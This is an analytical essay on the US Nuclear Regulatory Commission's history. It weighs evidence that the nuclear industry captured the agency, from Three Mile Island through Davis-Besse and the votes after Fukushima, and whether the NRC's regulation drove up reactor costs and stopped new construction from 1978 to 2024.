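On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water out of the reactor. The water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, misled the operators into thinking the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the pumps that were injecting more. For over two hours they did not realise they were losing coolant.

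Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had also interrupted the emergency injection during an incident in September 1977. The NRC's published account listed the incident under "valve malfunction" and left out what the operators did. In 1978 an NRC inspector raised the matter inside the agency, without result for about five months. One week before the accident at Three Mile Island, he went directly to two of the commissioners, who thought his complaint deserved a closer look.

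Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the NRC, with its existing "organization, staff, and attitudes", could not provide an acceptable level of safety. The commission thought the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected safety as a whole, and quoted a sitting NRC commissioner who still believed the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

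The NRC concentrated its reviews and inspections on equipment labelled "safety-related", and the utility proposed the labels. The relief valve that stuck open was not labelled safety-related because a second valve behind it could close the line. The second valve was not labelled safety-related either, because it had the relief valve in front of it. Shortly before the accident, the inspector responsible for Unit 2 had completed an inspection by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without physically examining any equipment.

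Other failures also allowed licensing to continue despite safety concerns. The staff could license a plant without solving a problem if they called it "generic", meaning that it affected many plants. In 1976 the outside experts of the ACRS asked for more study of possible accidents before Unit 2 began commercial operation. The staff called this a generic issue and granted the operating licence two years later with the question still open. The Kemeny Commission also noted a reluctance to order major changes to a plant that was already largely paid for, a weakness of the two-step procedure that Fermi 1 had exposed.

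Most of this looks like inattention, but one weak decision can be traced to the industry. As early as 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, objected that the instruments would cover accidents that plants did not have to be designed for, and its opposition delayed the requirement. At Three Mile Island the control room could not display the full range of temperatures in the core, which added to the confusion. The delay meets the test for capture fairly well, though it is only one decision.

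The evidence on penalties is more mixed. Government auditors found in early 1979 that the NRC had sometimes reduced fines to spare a company financial hardship. After the Three Mile Island accident, it proposed to fine the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, $155,000, which was the legal maximum according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. That was about 0.03% of the price of a $500 million plant. Congress had set the maximum, so it was at least as responsible as the commission for the small fine.

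The NRC's enforcement office put most of the blame for the Three Mile Island accident on the operators, finding that it would not have happened if they had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. But the Kemeny Commission found that the operators had not known they were losing coolant and that the procedures were inconsistent and misleading. Metropolitan Edison's training programme had also met the NRC's standards, so blaming the operators did little to clear the NRC of responsibility.

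### A single administrator or a stronger chairman

The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the five-member commission with a single administrator from outside the agency. The administrator would serve a long term that did not coincide with the President's, but the President could dismiss him at will. Although the panel worried about the NRC's sympathy for industry, it wanted to bring the agency closer to the White House. Its findings suggest that the commissioners had insulated themselves mainly from their own staff. The panel found that they knew too little about their agency, had delegated about three quarters of licensing decisions to an appeal board, and, to stay impartial, had drawn up needlessly strict rules about whom they could talk to.

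The panel proposed other checks on the administrator besides the President. A committee of up to fifteen people, including at least one state governor and members of the general public, would report on the agency and the industry every year. The ACRS would gain the right to intervene in licensing hearings and to start a rulemaking. The agency would have to presume in favour of a safety improvement unless the costs clearly outweighed it.

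Mitchell Rogovin, whose firm studied the Three Mile Island accident for the NRC, found that five equally responsible commissioners dealt separately with office directors who ran their own "independent fiefdoms", and he called for a major reorganisation. In January 1980 the General Accounting Office (GAO) published a five-year audit of the NRC that Congress had ordered in 1974. In testimony summarised in its *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, the GAO called the NRC's first five years complacent and said the commissioners had set no measurable goals and had not controlled policy. The GAO did not insist on replacing the commission with a single head, but said that Congress should strengthen the chairman if it kept the commission.

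Carter chose that course. The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a fact sheet for the press, said that no official reported to the chairman. The commission could not delegate its emergency powers to one member, so during an accident all five had to deliberate and vote while a governor waited for advice.

Under the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, the commission kept the power to set policy, make rules and decide cases. The chairman got everything else, including daily supervision of the staff through the executive director and sole command in an emergency, after which he had to report to the other commissioners. The plan also let any employee go straight to the commissioners if he thought a critical safety problem was being neglected. This wrote into law the route the inspector had taken in 1979.

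Most of the commissioners opposed the plan. Ahearne (1980), in *Statement of John F. Ahearne, Chairman, U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, presented the majority's case to Congress while making clear that he disagreed; he would have preferred a single administrator. The majority feared that the chairman could overpower his colleagues by choosing the senior staff and controlling what the other members learned. They also feared that the White House would gain private influence over nuclear safety, because the President could appoint and remove the chairman. A single administrator would at least answer openly to the President, so the majority thought the plan combined the worst features of a commission and a single administrator.

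Their lobbying had some effect. They had asked to keep control over five more senior appointments, and Carter (1980), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan*, gave the commission a say in four. The final plan also let a majority of commissioners decide whether a matter belonged to the commission when that was in doubt. On 30 May the House rejected a resolution to block the plan.

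The majority's fear partly came true in 2011, when four commissioners complained to President Obama's chief of staff that Chairman Gregory Jaczko was intimidating the staff and the ACRS. Congressional Republicans accused him of withholding information from his colleagues, while Democrats defended him. Stein recounts that the White House quietly pressed Jaczko to resign rather than removing him, and that the problem lasted another seven months.

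These changes did little to limit industry influence. A stronger chairman could bring order to the agency's semi-independent offices, which was a gain for safety, but a chairman sympathetic to the utilities now had more ways to help them.

### "Coziness" and the watch list

In December 1987, the Democratic majority of the House Subcommittee on General Oversight and Investigations revived the charge of capture. Its report, *NRC coziness with industry* (1988), accused the commission of acting as the industry's advocate and yielding to industry "ultimatums" after closed meetings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Calls for Firing of Nuclear Commissioner*, the report contained few new disclosures, and the subcommittee approved it three to two on party lines.

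The majority's charge about drug and alcohol use fits the test well. Reports of workers using them on duty were rising, and the majority said the NRC had given in to pressure and left the problem to the companies. The majority also accused senior officials of undermining an investigation into a utility. The two Republicans called the report "overly critical and in some cases vicious", but agreed that Congress should set up an outside unit to investigate such cases.

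The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, cited the shutdown of nine of the country's 108 licensed plants for safety deficiencies as proof that the agency was tough. The shutdowns are some evidence of that, since each idle plant cost its owner money every day, but a regulator that had let plants deteriorate for years might also end up with nine of them shut. The industry's lobby complained that the NRC's lack of direction and unpredictable policy made life harder for utilities, but a company can sincerely make that complaint and still get its way on the rules it cares about most.

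The majority's most personal charge was that Commissioner Thomas Roberts had destroyed evidence about the leak of a sensitive document to a Louisiana utility under investigation. Roberts called the charges unproven and expected a Justice Department investigation to clear him. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressman Asks Ouster of NRC Member* reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Sam Gejdenson, again asked President Reagan to dismiss Roberts for malfeasance.

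The removal rule allows dismissal for malfeasance, so it did not prevent Reagan from dismissing Roberts, but Gejdenson could only ask for Roberts to go. Roberts had been treasurer of George Bush's 1980 presidential campaign, and Bush was now Reagan's vice president. For-cause protection helps shield an honest commissioner from a President who wants to remove him, but it provides no way to remove a bad commissioner whom the President would rather keep.

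*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, made the broadest case that industry had captured the NRC. Its title came from an NRC official's remark in 1987. The report counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had still not made, some for problems the NRC had declared "resolved" as early as 1978. Since 1984, the agency had closed 33 of 62 high-priority generic safety issues without requiring plants to do anything.

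Those 33 decisions are weaker evidence than they seem. The NRC counts an issue as resolved when it has either set a requirement or documented why no change is needed, and a regulator that studies possible dangers should find that some are not real dangers. A critic would have to show that particular issues should have led to a new rule. The delays are harder to excuse. A widely used fire barrier turned out to be flammable, and 80 reactors had not replaced it even though both the NRC and the companies knew about the problem.

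The evidence about inspectors is more direct. In 1993 some inspectors told the agency's inspector general that their superiors had discouraged them from finding violations, and that inspectors who found violations lost rewards or promotions. The GAO also found that plant owners, not NRC inspectors, had first discovered all 16 significant events that the NRC reported for that year. The agency replied that licensees were responsible for safety and that inspectors could check only a small part of their work. That is true of almost any inspectorate, and it gives companies a good deal of control over what the regulator learns.

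But the companies did not always get their way. Ivan Selin, a former NRC chairman, recalled that the industry at first denied a problem with motor-operated valves without investigating it. The agency then spent a long time proving the problem existed. A captured regulator could easily have accepted the denial and dropped the matter.

In 1996 the NRC's watch list of plants that needed closer attention had eleven reactors on it, including all three at Millstone in Connecticut. An engineer there had complained that the owner routinely moved a reactor's entire load of fuel into the storage pool during refuelling, sooner than the licence allowed. NRC staff had known about the practice for years and not stopped it. They thought it was safe, and other plants did much the same. After the complaint reached the national press, the NRC kept the reactors shut until the commissioners approved a restart,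 and one never ran again.

Millstone offers evidence both for and against capture. The staff had let a company ignore the terms of its licence because they thought the breach was harmless, and it took an insider and a good deal of embarrassment to change their minds. The agency then imposed a penalty far more expensive than any fine.

### Davis-Besse

The best-documented case was at Davis-Besse, the plant whose 1977 incident the NRC had misfiled. The plant's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Tubes called nozzles, which house the control rod drives, pass through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle cracks, water leaks onto the lid and the acid can eat into the steel. A nozzle that cracks around its circumference could also break loose, leaving a hole that lets the cooling water escape.

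In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most prone to cracking to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002) reports that the company told the NRC an early shutdown could be costly and might cause power shortages in Ohio. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, points out that such cracks had already turned up at every other American plant of the same kind.

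By 21 November the staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor. Eight days later the director of reactor regulation accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February, 47 days past the deadline, if FirstEnergy took extra precautions. The company had asked for 90 extra days.

In early March the company found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid, where acid had eaten through most of the steel. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

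On 30 December 2002, the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reported that the delay "was driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The staff had a well-documented case for a shutdown but seemed to want absolute proof of danger before acting, when the legal test was only whether they had reasonable assurance of safety. They had also accepted the company's extra precautions without fully understanding them.

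The commissioners unanimously rejected nearly all of this. Meserve (2003), writing as the NRC's chairman in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, said the relevant experts had agreed that running the plant until February posed no significant safety concern, and that only then had anyone considered the company's costs. He added that the August bulletin had always allowed a later inspection if the owner could justify it, and that the cracks turned out to be of the size and type the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision-makers by the corrosion, since none of them had known about it. He conceded that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and understood the precautions better.

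Meserve had a fair point about hindsight. The 47 days did not cause the hole, which had been growing for a long time, though they did leave the reactor running with a badly weakened lid. He seems to me less convincing about costs. Bell had noted that reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" was one of the agency's official performance goals, so the staff had been told by their own employer to consider FirstEnergy's expenses, and the company did not need to ask. That goal may have been sensible policy, or it may have been a result of capture, and it is hard to tell which using the test for capture.

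The more damaging question is what the NRC should have known. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer with the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream (2002) that boric acid had covered parts of the vessel so thickly in 1998 that workers couldn't see the metal, and that FirstEnergy had not reported the early signs of corrosion. If so, the owner misled its regulator, which is different from capturing it. But the GAO reproduced a photograph of rust and acid on the lid that the NRC's resident inspector had seen during refuelling in 2000. As in 1978, the agency had a warning that did not reach the people making the decision.

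After the discovery, the NRC was strict. Within a week it had barred the plant from restarting without its approval (NRC 2002, letter to the company), and it set up a special panel to oversee the repairs.

### The votes after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The following year the NRC ordered American plants to obtain portable pumps and generators and improve the vents on reactors of Fukushima's type. Its staff then recommended filters on those vents, to catch radioactive material if operators had to release steam after a meltdown. The industry opposed the filters, arguing that they were not worth the cost, and the commissioners declined to require them.

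In 2019 the commission approved a permanent rule on such extreme events, but a bare majority removed a requirement that plants protect their emergency equipment against newly calculated floods and earthquakes. The majority thought the existing rules already provided adequate protection and that the agency could deal with plants case by case. The two dissenters thought it made little sense to spend years working out the real hazards and then not require plants to prepare for them.

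In both votes the commissioners were less strict than their own technical staff, as the industry preferred, and two such votes begin to suggest a pattern. But the way presidents choose commissioners is a simpler explanation than capture. Stein notes that presidents have chosen some commissioners to tighten the rules after Fukushima and others to loosen them, and a commissioner who votes as everyone expected at his confirmation has not been captured. Whether the industry influenced the nominations is a separate question, and for-cause protection has no bearing on it.

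### The case against capture

The industry's and the NRC's best argument is that no American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but Davis-Besse shows that the record could easily have been different.

The reforms after Three Mile Island are better evidence against capture, because they cost the industry money. The NRC says it put much more emphasis on operator training, emergency planning and severe accidents that start with small equipment failures. These were largely the things it had neglected before the accident. Critics of capture theories can also point to the companies' constant complaints of over-regulation and to long shutdowns like Millstone's.

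The NRC's reliance on industry fees is weaker evidence of capture than it appears. In 1996 licensees' fees paid for nearly all of its budget, which the Project on Government Oversight saw as part of the problem. But Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and a utility that dislikes its regulator cannot switch to another, as a company can switch auditors. The fees do create a subtler risk, because an agency funded by a fixed group of reactors has some reason to want them to stay open.

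The cases support a narrower charge than capture. The NRC depended on its licensees for information, gave them the benefit of the doubt when the danger was uncertain, and was slow to notice warnings from its own staff. Those habits helped the industry, and in a few cases, such as the control-room instruments, the industry clearly applied pressure. But the agency also repeatedly acted against companies once it had proof of a serious problem, which is hard to reconcile with a steady tendency to serve them. That record is less reassuring to someone who thinks a regulator should act before it has proof.

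### The weapons plants as a comparison

Unlike commercial reactors, the plants that made nuclear weapons had no outside licensing agency. After 1974, ERDA, and later the Department of Energy, owned these sites, set their production targets and judged their safety. The private companies that ran them answered to the same officials on both safety and plutonium production.

Tanks of radioactive waste leaked into the soil at Hanford in Washington state, and contamination reached the groundwater there and at other sites. The government estimates that the remaining clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and taxpayers will pay nearly all of it. At the end of the 1980s Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent panel that can investigate the sites and recommend changes to the Secretary of Energy. The board cannot license plants or issue fines, so the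 Department of Energy still had the final say.

Commercial reactors licensed by the NRC have left nothing in the ground comparable to the waste from the AEC's weapons plants. This is partly because making plutonium for bombs means dissolving used fuel in acid, which leaves large volumes of liquid waste, whereas a power plant mostly stores its used fuel as solid rods. Much of the damage also dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when the AEC was racing the Soviet Union and few people outside the programme were allowed to know what it was dumping. A different regulator in 1975 would still have inherited the tanks of liquid waste.

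The weapons plants are still some evidence that an agency shouldn't inspect itself. They are much weaker evidence for insulating the inspector from the President, because an ordinary executive agency with the power to license the plants might have caught the same leaks.

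## Did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stop new reactors? 1978–2024

Other critics accuse the NRC of the opposite failure, blocking reactors that it should have allowed. President Trump made this charge in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. The NRC has authorised far fewer since then, and only two of those, Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle in Georgia, have entered commercial operation. The comparison is a little unfair to the NRC, because it counts reactors by the date of their construction permits, and the NRC issued the operating licences for many of the 133.

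The NRC's recent review times also look bad. The table covers six applications for a combined licence, which lets a company build a reactor at a particular site and, after meeting certain conditions, run it. The dates come from the NRC's lists, including *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* and *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications*, and from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

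| Plant | Application | Licence | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | March 2008 | February 2012 | 3.9 |
| Fermi 3, Michigan | September 2008 | May 2015 | 6.6 |
| Levy 1 and 2, Florida | July 2008 | October 2016 | 8.2 |
| South Texas 3 and 4 | September 2007 | February 2016 | 8.4 |
| Turkey Point 6 and 7, Florida | June 2009 | April 2018 | 8.8 |
| William States Lee 1 and 2, South Carolina | December 2007 | December 2016 | 9.0 |

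NuScale, which designs small modular reactors to be built in factories, asked the NRC to certify its design in January 2017. The staff finished their technical review in August 2020, but the NRC did not issue the certification until January 2023. The certification covered only the design, so a customer would still need a licence for a site.

### How regulation can delay a reactor

Regulation did the most obvious harm to plants that were under construction when the rules changed. In the 1970s a construction permit covered only a preliminary design, and some utilities began building before their engineers had finished the drawings. The AEC and then the NRC issued regulatory guides that described acceptable ways to meet the rules. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, in which the number of guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.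 The changes often applied to unfinished plants, and crews sometimes had to tear out completed work and redo it.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), written for Congress, describes the effect on building sites. To hold pipes still in an earthquake, builders replaced simple supports costing a few hundred dollars with shock-absorbing ones costing many thousands of dollars. Structural steel supports cost two or three times as much as supports of the same quality on other construction projects, and quality control accounted for nearly all the difference. Construction labor rose from about 3.5 hours per kilowatt of capacity on a typical plant started in 1967 to about 21.6 hours on plants due for completion in 1982–85.

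Hearings gave opponents another way to delay a plant. A utility that has borrowed heavily to build a reactor pays interest while it waits to sell electricity, so a delay can do it serious harm even if opponents lose their case. The NRC must also hold a hearing before it authorises construction, even if nobody objects, under a requirement Congress introduced in 1957.

The most damaging opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island were public officials. A commenter on Pielke's essay, who says he was the NRC's project manager for the plant, recalls that the county and Governor Mario Cuomo refused to take part in evacuation planning. The NRC eventually licensed Shoreham to run at a quarter of full power, but it never ran above 5 per cent. By the same account, its owner had to construct a new building for emergency generators because the original supplier had ignored the quality requirements.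 The NRC gave local politicians leverage by insisting on evacuation plans, but it also issued licences to the plant, so Shoreham is an awkward example of a regulator blocking a reactor.

Companies whose reactors do not use ordinary water have a different problem, because the NRC wrote many of its detailed rules for light-water reactors. The emergency cooling criteria of 1973, for example, make little sense for a reactor with no zirconium fuel tubes and no steam. Its designer has to work out which rules do not fit, ask for exemptions and propose substitutes. NRC staff then have to judge the substitutes with little precedent.

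Oklo applied in March 2020 to build such a reactor, the Aurora, in Idaho. The NRC accepted the application for review that June and denied it in 2022, saying the company had left large gaps in its account of possible accidents. One denial isn't enough to show whether the rules blocked a sound design or the company submitted a poor application. The NRC's stated reason suggests a poor application, though an applicant with no suitable rules to follow is also more likely to leave gaps.

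The executive order also blames hourly billing, saying that the NRC prolongs its reviews to "maximize fees". The NRC's almost complete reliance on industry fees dates from a 1990 budget law. The agency bills applicants for the hours its staff spend on their cases, at roughly $300 an hour in recent years, and recovers most of the rest of its budget through annual charges on existing licensees. But Congress sets the total, so a longer review costs the applicant more and other licensees less, and the NRC receives the same amount.

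Hourly billing also harms applicants because they cannot know the total in advance, and start-ups have to pay for years before they earn anything. The staff lose nothing if a review takes longer than planned. Owners of existing plants had reason to complain about the expense too, because their annual charges paid for general work on new kinds of reactor, which some of them would never buy.

The last explanation is that people blame the commission for accidents but not for sound reactors that never get built. This gives it a reason to ask for one more study, but the effect is hard to measure. Stein offers some indirect evidence. From 2019, the commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60 days, and they finished only 20 per cent of votes on time. Some of the delay was deliberate. When only three members were serving, one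 could block a decision by not voting. Such delay could come from party politics as easily as from fear of an accident.

### Utilities stopped ordering before Three Mile Island

The record of reactor orders does not support the simplest version of the charge, that the NRC killed the industry by cracking down after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, utilities ordered no reactors after 1978, and cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 that they had ordered after 1975. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) reports that 40 per cent of all American cancellations came before the accident.

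Utilities had greatly overestimated how fast electricity demand would grow. Demand grew by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6 per cent a year from 1973 to 1982. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1972, expected it to take ten years and assumed the old growth rate would have planned for demand to double. At the new rate, demand would have grown by less than 30 per cent. Utilities kept finishing plants they had already started, and the country's spare generating capacity rose from about 21 per cent above peak demand in 1973 to about 33 per cent in 1982.

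Utilities were also finding it harder to raise money. Almost 80 per cent had a bond rating of AA or better at the start of the 1970s, but by 1981 fewer than a quarter did. Inflation pushed up interest rates and construction costs. By 1981 the average utility's shares sold for 70 per cent of book value, so selling new shares to pay for a plant would have reduced the value of existing shares.

Many owners abandoned reactors they had permission to build. The NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* shows that Jamesport 1 and 2, Hope Creek 2, Marble Hill 1 and 2, and Midland 1 all had construction permits when their owners cancelled them between 1980 and 1986.

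Low demand and expensive credit hurt coal plants too, yet utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units between 1972 and 1983, partly because nuclear plants had become so much more expensive. After inflation, the cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold between plants completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while the cost of a coal plant roughly tripled. Reactors also took longer to build. The average time from construction permit to commercial operation rose from 60–80 months for permits issued in 1966–71 to about 120 months for those issued in 1971–74, while coal plants took about 60 months throughout the period.

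Reactor orders dried up before Three Mile Island, so the NRC's response to the accident cannot explain the decline. But regulation had been tightening since the early 1970s, and it may have partly caused the rising costs that put utilities off.

### How much of the cost rise came from regulation?

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the broadest study of reactor costs in 2016. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, describes cost records for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. The study measured "overnight" cost, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, with no interest to pay. It found that costs had risen steeply in the United States, risen much less in several other countries,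 and fallen in South Korea. The three concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

In results reported by Pielke, American reactors that were under construction at the time of Three Mile Island and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. If regulation caused the whole difference, it would account for about 64 per cent of the cost of a typical late plant. That is surely an overestimate, because costs were already climbing quickly and some of the plants still unfinished in 1979 were late for reasons specific to those plants.

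The Office of Technology Assessment used Komanoff's figures, in 1982 dollars and without interest, to compare plants by permit date. Plants with permits issued around 1967 cost $400 to $500 per kilowatt. Those with permits from 1970–71 cost $900 to $1,300, although utilities generally finished them in 1976–78, before the Three Mile Island accident. The AEC had already noted rising costs in March 1968, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, though some of the increases affected every kind of power station.

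Koomey and his co-authors criticized the 2016 study for leaving out interest, which they argued makes no economic sense for plants that take many years to build. They also objected that the French figures left out €10 billion of construction costs and that the South Korean data came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been audited. They read the study's graphs as showing rising costs from the 1970s onwards in almost every country except South Korea. They agreed that Three Mile Island had raised costs, partly through tighter regulation, but did not estimate regulation's share of the total.

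In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues pointed out that, by the study's own figures, interest made up an average of 46 per cent of the upfront cost of an American reactor. They compared final costs with original budgets for 180 reactors in seven countries. The median reactor ran 65 per cent over budget, and more than 97 per cent overran. They did not estimate regulation's share either.

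Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused different questions, such as how costs change over time and how far a project exceeds its estimate. The distinction is fair, since a country could build cheap reactors that always overran their budgets. But the critics are right that overnight cost is a poor measure of what a buyer pays.

Leaving out interest also understates the harm a slow regulator can do. In one example from the Office of Technology Assessment, a plant that took 8 years to build cost 30 per cent more than its overnight price, after removing general inflation, and one that took 12 years cost 48 per cent more. The extra four years raised the real cost by about 14 per cent with no change in the design. Delay was expensive, but it can't explain a fivefold increase.

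Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, came closest to measuring the effect of regulation. Technologies are usually expected to get cheaper with practice. Engineers express this as a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. For 107 American reactors the rate was minus 115 per cent, meaning that each doubling multiplied the cost by about 2.15. In three of the four standard designs they examined separately, the first plant was the cheapest.

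Next they compared the cost of the same Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987, using 61 cost accounts from a Department of Energy database. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 per cent of the rise. Pielke links that figure to changing NRC requirements, but the study does not say how much of it regulation caused. The database's 1988 explanation lists new safety rules and codes, designs that kept changing in response, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale among workers.

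To get closer to estimating how much of the cost increase came from regulation, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building. They broke its cost into factors such as wages, material prices, wall thickness and the amount of steel or concrete a worker installs per hour. They then divided the total rise among these factors by comparing the logarithms of their changes. If wages rise by 20 per cent while output per hour halves, for example, labour cost rises by a factor of 2.4. The method attributes about 79 per cent of that rise to lower output per hour, because the logarithm of 2 is nearly four times the logarithm of 1.2.

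The method cannot show why output fell, so the researchers relied on judgement, informed by patents and engineering papers. They attributed about 30 per cent of the rise in the containment building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections directly interfering with site work. They assigned roughly another 30 per cent to research and development, including new designs, and most of the remainder to other declines in site performance. Regulation's share could be higher, since some design changes also served safety. But the model left out indirect costs, and the containment building's direct cost was only 3 or 4 per cent of the cost of a plant, so more evidence is needed before applying the 30 per cent to whole reactors.

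The same study's evidence on productivity supports both sides. The amount of steel and concrete nuclear workers installed per hour fell five to six times faster than in American construction generally, with a sharp drop between 1979 and 1980. Something particular to nuclear plants was slowing the work, and new rules after Three Mile Island are the obvious candidate. But interviews with workers showed that they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours. The main causes were missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashes between crews, much of which a utility could have fixed without asking the NRC.

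Differences between owners support the same conclusion. The Office of Technology Assessment expected Duke Power's McGuire plant to cost $840 per kilowatt and Shoreham to cost about $3,500, in the same year's dollars, although the NRC regulated both. Labour was more expensive in the Northeast, where Shoreham was located, but experience also lowered costs, by 8 to 10 per cent for each site a company had already built on. Regulation seems to have been a large cause of the cost rise in the 1970s and early 1980s, and experienced builders coped with it much better than beginners.

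### Reactors in other countries

France's first large series of reactors consisted of 34 units of about 900 megawatts, and each typically took 65 to 90 months to build. American plants of the late 1970s often took 150 to 200 months. Japanese reactors started between 1960 and 2004 took about 48 months on average. South Korea's overnight construction cost fell by about half over 25 years, though its newest plants cost somewhat more. China's first large reactors at Daya Bay cost about $5,180 per kilowatt, and its recent Hualong One units cost about $1,300.

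Pielke, who collected these figures, concludes that American costs rose because of policy choices. The causes he lists include rule changes during construction, the variety of American designs, weak supply chains and the large number of separate utilities. France and South Korea each had a single national utility that repeated a design and learned from it, whereas the United States had four reactor manufacturers and dozens of designs. More efficient NRC procedures would not have changed that industry structure.

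The French costs are disputed, and recent South Korean plants were late partly because of a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts, so a low price is not always a sign of good regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues also list large overruns outside the NRC's jurisdiction, at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, Flamanville 3 in France and Hinkley Point C in Britain. France was once the model of steady construction, so its overrun suggests that a country can lose the skill of building reactors after a long gap, whoever regulates them.

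### What the NRC and Congress changed before 2025

In 1985 the NRC limited its power to order changes, called backfits, at plants it had already approved. Under the backfit rule, the agency must show that a change would substantially increase protection of the public and that the benefit justifies the cost. The test does not apply to changes needed for adequate protection or to bring a plant into line with existing rules. A federal appeals court struck down the first version in 1987 because it might have let the NRC weigh costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC issued a corrected version the next year.

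Pielke describes the backfit rule as the source of the NRC's power to change designs during construction, and wants Congress to set a threshold for using it. The rule already sets one, though a later commission would find a threshold in a statute harder to relax. The rule came too late for most plants of the 1970s, which their owners had finished, nearly finished or cancelled by 1985, but it still restrains the NRC's staff. When the industry argued after Fukushima that filtered vents were not worth the cost, it was using the test that the rule had made decisive.

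In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that defined for the first time how much risk from reactors it would accept. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. An American's chance of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year.

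The staff turned these goals into a working target of at most one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With 100 reactors running, that would allow about one damaged core a century. The goals gave the agency a reason to leave smaller risks alone, but they were policy, not a legal requirement. The NRC can still demand more than the goals imply, and "adequate protection" still has no numerical definition.

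The NRC introduced the combined licence in 1989 to deal with the weakness that Fermi 1 had exposed in the two-step procedure. A company could now settle the design and the site before it started building. The NRC would then check that the finished plant met the criteria written into the licence.

The first real test came after 2007, when the Department of Energy announced loan guarantees for new reactors. According to *Feds Approve New Nuclear Powerplant Units in Georgia*, in the construction trade magazine ENR, 14 utilities applied to build 26 reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 reactors at eight sites. Their owners have completed two. The owners of Virgil C. Summer, in South Carolina, stopped building in 2017 after spending $9 billion, and Duke Energy gave up its licence for Levy in 2018 without building the reactors. The American Nuclear Society reported at the time that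 some other applicants were no longer planning to build soon when they received their licences.

The NRC approved these 14 reactors, so they are poor evidence that it stopped new reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the long gap in construction largely to cheaper gas-fired power and memories of earlier delays. Utilities might have built a few more plants if they had received their licences sooner, but gas prices had already fallen steeply by 2009, so even a review as quick as Vogtle's would have ended too late for the others. It is also unclear how much of an eight-year review was the NRC's delay and how much came from an applicant in no hurry.

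At Vogtle, the review took under four years and ended in a combined licence, which gave the owners a settled approval. Construction took more than eleven years, and the two reactors cost about $35 billion. A 2024 Department of Energy report, which Pielke summarises, attributed the time and cost to components that failed inspection and needed rework, late deliveries of prefabricated modules, incomplete engineering when construction began, and a workforce with no recent experience. Workers at Vogtle and Summer installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues.

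Congress addressed delay more directly in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019. The Act made the NRC publish schedules for its reviews and report on how well it met them. It removed some work on advanced reactors from the costs that licensees must cover, limited the annual charges on operating plants, and told the NRC to write new rules, later called Part 53, that would suit any type of reactor. But the schedules were not binding, and the slow commission votes that Stein counted all came after the Act.

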